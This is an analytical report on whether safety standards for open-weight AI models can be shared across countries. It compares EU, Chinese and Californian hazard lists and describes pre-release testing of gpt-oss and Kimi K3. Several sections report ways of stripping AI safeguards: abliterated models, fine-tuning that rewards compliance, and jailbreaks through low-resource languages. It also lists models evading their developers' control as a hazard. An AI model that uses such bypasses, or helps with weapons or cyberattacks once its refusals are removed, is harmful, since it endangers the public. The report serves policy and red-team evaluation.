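# Whether a Safety Standard for Open-Weight AI Models Can Be Universal or Must Be Country-Specific

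## What an open-weight model is and what a safety standard contains

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer publishes a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine how it responds. A safety standard is a written set of requirements that a model must meet before or after release. Countries can keep different rules for toys and drugs because customs officers can stop dangerous ones at the border. People can send a file of weights across any border over an ordinary internet connection, so it is much less clear that countries can keep different rules for open-weight models.

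### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, states that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

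The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model in the eleven days between, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, which makes it a useful example for illustrating each part of a standard.

The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes to download. Few people could run it at home, as Moonshot recommended a cluster of 64 or more AI chips in its launch announcement, Kimi (2026). But people can use K3 on someone else's chips, and Willison found seven providers already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter.

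"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which in software means that anyone can inspect, change and redistribute the whole work. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Licences often add conditions too. K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. For safety, the missing data matters less than the weights, because a person needs the weights to change how the model behaves.

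People usually change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Developers use it to adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and the same procedure can train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

That possibility divides safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from helping with harm, into two groups. Some are built into the weights when the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Others are part of a hosted service. When a customer uses a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, each request goes to the provider's computers. There, separate programs called classifiers can block it, staff can review suspicious patterns, and the company can close the account. *How Far Behind the Frontier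 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of a published model. Refusal training remains in each copy, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points to thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. These are copies from which someone has deliberately removed the guardrails. The paper also describes evidence that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something else, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

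The government test of K3 shows the difference between the two groups of safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares K3 with closed American models. The testers had to switch off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what those models could do, but those safeguards stay on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

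### Why nobody can take a published file back

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Hugging Face or GitHub can delete the copy it hosts, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misusers. But a determined misuser needs only one copy that survives on another site or somebody's disk.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, because those copies send no data back. A hospital or a law firm with confidential records might prefer an open-weight model for this reason. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for all users at once, whereas Moonshot can publish a corrected K3 but cannot make anyone switch to it.

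Most importantly here, no one can confine the file to one country. A company that hosts a model can refuse customers in a given country or serve them a more heavily filtered version, but a developer has no such control over downloaded copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. So a government that allows a developer to publish a model in practice makes that decision for every other government too.

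AISI counts the permanence of an open-weight release among its benefits, because users gain a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against reading that as proof of safety. The case for caution rests mainly on what later models will be able to do, since misjudging a strong model could do more harm than misjudging a weak one, and neither release can be undone.

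### Laws, technical standards and company policies

The term "safety standard" can refer to a law, a technical standard or a developer's own policy, which differ in whom they bind. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act or China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, binds everyone within a government's jurisdiction. A technical standard sets out a method and comes from a standards body or a specialist agency. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which binds nobody until a law or a contract requires its use. A developer's own policy binds only the developer, who can rewrite it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and they describe most risk management in the field as voluntary.

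The categories overlap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is meant to help developers comply with the binding Act. The practical difference between the documents is whether an outsider can hold the developer to them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

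Each type also has a different geographical reach. A company policy shapes a model before release, so it affects every copy worldwide, but it covers only that company's models. A law covers many companies but has less force abroad. Technical standards spread easily between countries because a government gives up so little sovereignty by adopting one, but for the same reason adoption may change very little.

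### The six parts of a standard

A complete standard for open-weight releases needs six parts, whether or not it is legally binding. A country could agree to share some of them with other countries and set the rest itself.

1. The hazard list names the harms to prevent, such as help with building a biological weapon.
2. The test measures whether a model could contribute to those harms. It includes a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stricter duties begin. For open weights, testers have to examine the model without the hosted service's filters, and after hostile fine-tuning, because downloaders will have it in both conditions.
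3. The release rule settles who decides on publication and on what grounds. One common ground is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with the best available alternative.
4. The safeguards are the protections that the developer must train into the weights or place around its hosted version.
5. The exceptions permit researchers or testers to do what the standard otherwise forbids. They may involve managed access, in which the developer gives a model or a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.
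6. Enforcement covers who verifies compliance and what happens to a developer, a host or a user who breaks the rules.

OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 included several of these parts, all handled in-house. The company delayed publication for extra safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that the altered versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "high" capability. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and then published the weights. Özcan and colleagues call the approach sensible on its face, but object that the company set its own framework, measured against a changing baseline and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

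A release rule based on marginal risk is a problem for any country that sets its standard alone, because each model that a more permissive country allows to be released becomes part of the baseline for the next developer elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large increase in total risk.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues surveyed the EU, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the international summits, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may release an advanced model's weights. They favour a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Their survey dates from July 2025, and individual laws have changed since. There still appeared to be no shared release standard in September 2026, when Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is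 Key to Global AI Safety*, discussed mutual American and Chinese safety standards as something the two governments might eventually agree on.

### Three meanings of "universal"

People who want a universal standard can mean different things by it. One meaning is that every country adopts the same text, which governments can often agree to if the wording is loose enough. Suppose every country bans the release of models that give "substantial help" to a would-be bomb-maker. One regulator may count saving a chemist an afternoon as substantial help, while another may count only guiding a beginner from start to finish. The same model could then pass in one country and fail in the other.

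In a stronger sense, a standard is universal if the pass mark is the same everywhere, so a model that passes in one country passes in all of them. Countries could achieve this with differently worded laws if they accepted the same tests and pass mark. A standard is fully universal when both its text and its pass mark are the same in every country. It is country-specific when a country sets the harms covered, the pass mark, the exceptions or the enforcement for itself.

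The remaining meaning of "universal" requires no agreement between governments. If a developer could train a model so that no later fine-tuning would make it help with nerve agents, the restriction would hold wherever the model was used, including in countries that had signed no agreement. Whether anyone can do this is a technical question, but doing it would also be a political choice, because the developer, or the government that regulates the developer, would be deciding for everyone. A limit on political speech required by one country could be built into the weights in the same way, and it would then apply everywhere too.

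### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How urgent this is depends on how soon open-weight models gain dangerous abilities that first appear in closed models. AISI's July 2026 analysis estimated that delay for cyberattacks. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, and on simulated computer networks. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

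AISI gives less weight to the network result, which comes from a small set of simulations without active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they are probably slightly more capable than it measured. It cautioned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

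By the autumn, Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October. Some of those scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch's estimate of the gap is larger than AISI's, but the two groups used different measures, so the difference is poor evidence that the gap has widened.

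GLM-5.3 was also released with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so a reader might discount the comparison somewhat. AISI, which has no such stake, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

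The gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI measured an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release in November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the count continues until a better open-weight model appears. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap to the true frontier larger.

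AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. A standard would have to be ready within that time, which is very short compared with how long it takes to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. Meeting that deadline is harder because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out. Raschka found the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind its Chinese rival. At present, an American or European rule that bound only domestic developers would not cover the strongest open-weight models.

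## Which harms all countries list and which only some do

The EU, China and California have each published lists of the harms they want AI developers to prevent. All three list cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They disagree about much of the rest, most sharply about political speech.

### The lists side by side

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) lists four "specified systemic risks" that every company signing the chapter must assess. They are CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse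 material, non-consensual intimate images and discrimination. These count as systemic only if they arise from the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A small image generator that produces abuse images would therefore fall outside the Code, although its users could still be breaking criminal law.

China has two lists, both from TC260, its national standards committee for cybersecurity. One belongs to a national standard for public generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. The English version is CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It has 31 risks in five groups:

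- content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography
- discrimination, in nine forms
- commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

None of the 31 items mentions CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Both appear in the committee's other list, the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. They call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the risk that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models".

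In the United States, the main lists are in state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with CBRN weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds a parallel entry in the TC260 framework for each of these dangers.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | China's standard for AI services | China's Framework 2.0 | California's SB 53 |
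|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, a specified systemic risk | No | Yes, and missiles too | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, a specified systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes, a specified systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes, a specified systemic risk | Partly, as "false and harmful information" | The 2024 version had "cognitive warfare" | No |
| Content hostile to the state | No, and the Code treats threats to free expression as a risk | Yes, in the first group | Yes, among "information content risks" | No |
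| Discrimination | As a further example | Yes, in nine forms | Yes | No |
| Job losses | Only "economic security", as a further example | No | Yes | No |

The table makes the disagreement look larger than it is because the documents cover different kinds of risk. China's standard for services covers what a chatbot tells the public, while the EU Code and the California law cover what the most capable models could help someone do. European countries and the United States also restrict content, but mostly through criminal and civil laws that apply with or without AI. The Chinese standard does not mention weapons, but it has a catch-all entry for anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so the omission does not permit a chatbot to explain how to make them. However, a tester could meet every quota in the standard without asking any questions about weapons.

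Those quotas reflect Chinese priorities fairly well. The committee requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in the "core values" and discrimination groups, but only 20 for each of the others. Political content also comes first in binding law. Article 4 of China's 2023 rules, in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires generated content to adhere to core socialist values and forbids content that subverts state power. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and the EU by potential harm to individual rights. That contrast is roughly right for the binding rules but overstated for the newer standard, which includes a group of risks to individuals.

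Chinese concern about weapons also predates Framework 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* traces it to the first version, released in September 2024. The second version is more detailed. It warns that extremists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as quoted in Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Sheehan and Singer doubt that any of this will displace content control as the main driver of Chinese regulation, but they expect Chinese bodies to turn the framework into technical standards quickly.

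China Briefing, a business advisory publication, reports that in July 2026 China's TC260 published a draft standard for grading AI applications. The draft covers risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, "cognition and derivative risks", and ethics. China Briefing advises companies not to assume that complying with the EU's AI Act will also satisfy China's requirements, because China's conception of harm is broader.

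### The 2024 count of shared categories

The most systematic comparison of hazard lists, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024), is now more than two years old. It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and sixteen policies from nine AI companies. Zeng and colleagues went through every document line by line, listed each risk it mentioned and merged entries that differed only in wording. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would invent entries. They found 314 specific risks, which they sorted into 45 broader categories, then 16, and finally 4.

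Of the 45 categories, the EU's policies and China's each covered 23. For the United States, the paper gives 16 in one place and 20 in another. It counts seven categories shared by all three, but its text names ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations, discrimination, misrepresentation and advice in heavily regulated industries.

Weapons and cyberattacks were not on the shared list, partly because TC260 had not yet published its first framework and the study excluded company policies that tie a model's release to dangerous capabilities. The main American document in the study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the US government revoked in 2025. The count therefore reflects mid-2024, and the entries on weapons and cyberattacks that countries' lists now share are quite new.

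The study found that harassment was one of the few categories every company prohibited. It divided harassment into eleven specific acts, such as threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company's policy covered more than six. The study warns that policies can agree on a broad category without agreeing on anything specific within it. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. The rest came from non-binding provisions or from the EU's data protection law.

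Companies' policies followed the laws of the places where they did business. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the study, prohibited "disrupting social order", a category that includes subverting state authority. Their policies covered more than 90% of the risks in China's 2023 rules. But the licence for DeepSeek's model weights dealt in detail with only 5 of the 17 categories of harmful content, while the terms for its hosted platform covered nearly all of them. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, had a more detailed list than the terms for its own AI service.

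Several of the same researchers built a test, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), from these categories. Shared categories let testers in different countries compare results, even if each government decides which categories a model has to pass.

### Where national laws conflict

Some lists differ only in emphasis, but in other cases one country's law punishes what another's protects, as with statements about history. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way that could disturb the peace, while the First Amendment protects the same statement in the United States. China has had a specific criminal offence of insulting or slandering its "heroes and martyrs" since 2021. Company rules follow a similar pattern. Zeng and colleagues found that the French company Mistral prohibited denying major violent events such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and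 Baidu prohibited "whitewashing" wars of aggression.

Countries differ more on speech about religion and the state. Pakistan's penal code provides for the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, while England and Wales abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008. In Thailand, a person who insults the king can go to prison for up to fifteen years. Satirical sketches about monarchs are ordinary comedy in Britain, and most British users would think a model was faulty if it refused to write one.

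Countries agree very broadly on prohibiting sexual photographs of real children, but they agree less about drawings and computer-generated pictures. In England and Wales, a 2009 law makes it a crime to possess certain sexual drawings of children even if no real child was involved. When Japan banned possession of child pornography in 2014, it left out manga and animation. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002, and Congress responded the following year with a narrower law against obscene depictions, including drawings. All these countries could list "child sexual abuse material" as a harm, and their courts would still disagree about some drawings.

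The same answer about drugs or medicine can be helpful in one country and unlawful to act on in another. Canadian federal law lets adults grow up to four cannabis plants per household, while Singapore imprisons people for growing any. Drug companies may advertise prescription medicines to the public in the United States but not in the EU, so a model that drafts such an advertisement for use in the EU is helping a company break the law. "Advice in heavily regulated industries" was among the shared categories in the 2024 study, but the regulations that make advice good or bad vary by country.

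If a developer built the strictest rule from each country into the weights, Americans would lose lawful speech because of Thai law, and Canadians would lose advice on growing cannabis because of Singaporean law. The model would still not satisfy every country. TC260 anticipated models that avoid trouble by refusing to discuss politics, and its standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and national image. The model has to answer these questions without harming the national image.

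### A safeguard in one country and a defect in another

DeepSeek's models show that an answer written for one government can be considered a fault by another. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that covered political narratives among other subjects. It found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison, and it reported this as a shortcoming.

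Under the Chinese rules, much of the same behaviour counts as safety. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft standard for training data, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring content that criticises Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. A developer that followed such a standard closely would probably do worse in the American test.

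Some of the statements that CAISI counted were false, and a false statement about a historical event is false in any country, so the two governments' differences are not just a matter of taste. But the choice of what to look for was political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed CAISI to examine Chinese models for Party talking points, and CAISI did not look in the same way for American talking points. A third country deciding whether to use DeepSeek's weights could reasonably want a test that covered both.

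Because the weights were public, others could use ordinary fine-tuning to change what they disliked. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The company had experts identify about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model to answer them factually. Microsoft published its own retrained version two months later. Both companies thought they had repaired a fault, but from TC260's point of view they had removed a safeguard.

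Political rules trained into the weights therefore mainly affect people who use a model without modifying it. Most users still do, and many of them will not know which government's rules it contains.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over between languages

Even for a harm that every country lists, a model may behave safely in one language and not in another. Developers do much of their safety training in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4, then the leading model. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have done a lot of multilingual training since then, so the results are weak evidence about current models,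 but they show how misleading an English-only test can be.

National AI safety institutes tested the problem together in 2025, in an exercise led by Singapore's institute with partners including Japan, Kenya, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI model that graded the answers. The testers therefore needed human speakers of each language to check its grades. A later joint exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

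If one regulator tests in English and another in Telugu, the same model can get different results under identical rules. A universal pass mark therefore requires a common test in many languages, with each country supplying people to write and grade its part. This is fairly straightforward, but expensive.

Translation misses prompts that are harmful only to people who know the local background. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each one "global" or "local". People almost anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as instructions for violence. A local harm depends on a particular culture or history, such as a slur that people in other countries would not understand. The researchers then trained a model on both types and reduced harmful answers in six languages with little loss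 of general ability, so one model can evidently learn a good deal of local sensitivity. Their method does not settle what the model should do when speakers of two languages want opposite answers.

### Which harms need a common rule

In that study, "local" describes who recognises a harm, but where the damage falls also matters for a standard. An open-weight file crosses every border, though the damage it does may stay within one country. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the victim is usually the person who asked, but if it helps someone release a contagious virus, people may die even in countries that had banned the model.

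The case for a common rule is strongest for harms that countries agree on and that cross borders, because no country can protect itself from these with its own rules alone. Examples include engineered pathogens, attacks on widely used software, online fraud, and abuse images of real children, since copies circulate everywhere.

Most governments regard bad medical advice and discrimination in hiring as harms, but the damage stays largely in the country where the model is used. Countries can save work by borrowing each other's wording and tests, but a country that chose a lower pass mark would mostly be taking the risk for itself. Rules on cannabis or prescription advertising are even easier to leave to each country, because governments disagree about them and one country's choice has little effect on its neighbours.

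Political content is the hardest case. A model released in the United States can produce Thai-language insults to the Thai king, and a model released in China can give users in Africa a Chinese account of the world. The government that objects will see this as damage from abroad, while the country that released the model may see no harm. Similar wording in the lists can hide this conflict. The EU Code includes "harmful manipulation", and the first Chinese framework includes "cognitive warfare", according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). These sound like the same danger, but each side may have the other's messages in mind, so a shared entry under either name could commit them to very little.

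### Biological and cyber harms as a common core

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the harms usually proposed for a universal core, and there is good evidence that they belong on every list. The EU Code, the California law and China's Framework 2.0 all include them. Companies list much the same harms. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) treat the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups as a threat to international security. Their centre had discussed the subject with the Brookings Institution in Munich that February.

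Some evidence also comes from outside the three big jurisdictions. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues, whose survey has chapters on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous one had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI ability. However, the nominees gave only technical feedback, and the published list of nominating countries does not include the United States. Their participation shows that many governments think the subject is worth studying, but it does not show that they agree on a rule.

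The main objection is that lists can name the same harm but set different limits, and the existing lists do. For CBRN weapons, the EU Code covers models that "significantly" lower the barriers for malicious actors or "significantly" increase the impact they could achieve, without giving a number for either. California defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the result, as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Chinese framework suggests a different kind of measure, keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training.

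China, California and the EU all list biological weapons, but they could reach three different decisions about the same model. One example is a model trained on the whole published literature of virology that saves an experienced biologist some time but gives a beginner no real help. It would go against the Chinese advice because of its training data. In California the decision would depend on whether saving an expert time could materially contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and in the EU it would depend on what "significantly" means.

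Loss of control is even vaguer. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary derives two senses from the general meaning of "control": the system no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage it. The first sense might include an ordinary malfunction. The EU Code is closer to the second, because it focuses on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

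Biology and cyber also differ from each other, so treating them as a pair overstates how firmly countries agree on the core harms. Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons outright, so governments would give up nothing they openly claim by accepting a rule against helping to make them. No comparable treaty bans states from breaking into each other's computers, and many run agencies that do it. Defenders also need much of the same ability, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can help repair it or exploit it. A government might sincerely want to keep such a model from criminals and still want its own agencies and companies to have the best one available.

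A shared entry for biological weapons therefore looks achievable now, and so does one for cyberattacks if it covers only criminal use, not state use. Neither would be much use without an agreed limit, and the existing limits for content are poorly suited to these harms. TC260's standard passes a model if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a model that gave a working recipe for a pathogen in one answer out of ten would be a disaster. For harms this serious, regulators have to agree on a limit for what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it.

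## How a model is tested before its weights are released

Before an open-weight model is released, testers have to estimate what a determined misuser could do with a downloaded copy. A full test has five steps, in which the tester chooses a threat, removes the hosted service's filters, alters the model as a misuser might, compares the result with a baseline, and decides whether to publish. Some laws use training compute to identify the models that need this scrutiny, but training compute does not measure what a misuser could make a model do.

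### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, through all five steps and described the process in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose biological weapons and cyberattacks as the threats. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from being dangerously capable in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

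A tester also has to decide which kinds of attacker to test against. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, describes four: ordinary users who rely on tricks they find online, skilled developers who can fine-tune on one machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and a few actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Once the weights are released, all four can get them. An expert team can also remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves, so testing against amateurs alone would miss much of the danger.

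OpenAI imagined an attacker near the top of that range. The attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect dangerous data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Next, the testers removed the protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a downloader can trivially disable the filters around a hosted model, so guardrail-free testing leaves them off. But gpt-oss also had refusals trained into its weights. OpenAI trained it further with a reward for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability.

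The extra training had a large effect on the results. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the experts. A tester who had examined only the official version would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

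OpenAI then tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. For biology, it trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, including some that another model had inserted on purpose. For cyberattacks, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The biology training raised scores substantially, though the model still corrected laboratory procedures less well than experts. The cyber training raised scores very little. None of the models solved any of the five simulated networks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures were general, such as wasting time or abandoning promising approaches too early.

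OpenAI used its own closed model o3 and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as the baseline. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web.

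These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But OpenAI's training sets were small and its tools fairly simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

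The comparison with o3 supported the decision to publish, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

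The government test of Kimi K3 was much quicker and covered only cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI used two measures. The first, ExploitBench, is a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The second was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to measure the gap between open and closed models.

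| Measure | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it liked on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On average, K3 did clearly better than the best open-weight model of June 2026 but far worse than the closed models. But it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

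In a safety test, that one success may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try again. If K3's true success rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, ten more attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a rate of less than 1% or more than 40%.

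Comparing models by success rate alone leaves out price, which affects how often attackers can try. AISI estimated in July that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, so these are not prices for the same result. But on the shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

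The simulated attack was easier than a real one because the network had no defenders, contained a route deliberately built in for the attacker and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. But the published assessment describes no hostile fine-tuning, so K3's scores are better read as a minimum than as a worst case. The testers called the results preliminary and said that the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests.

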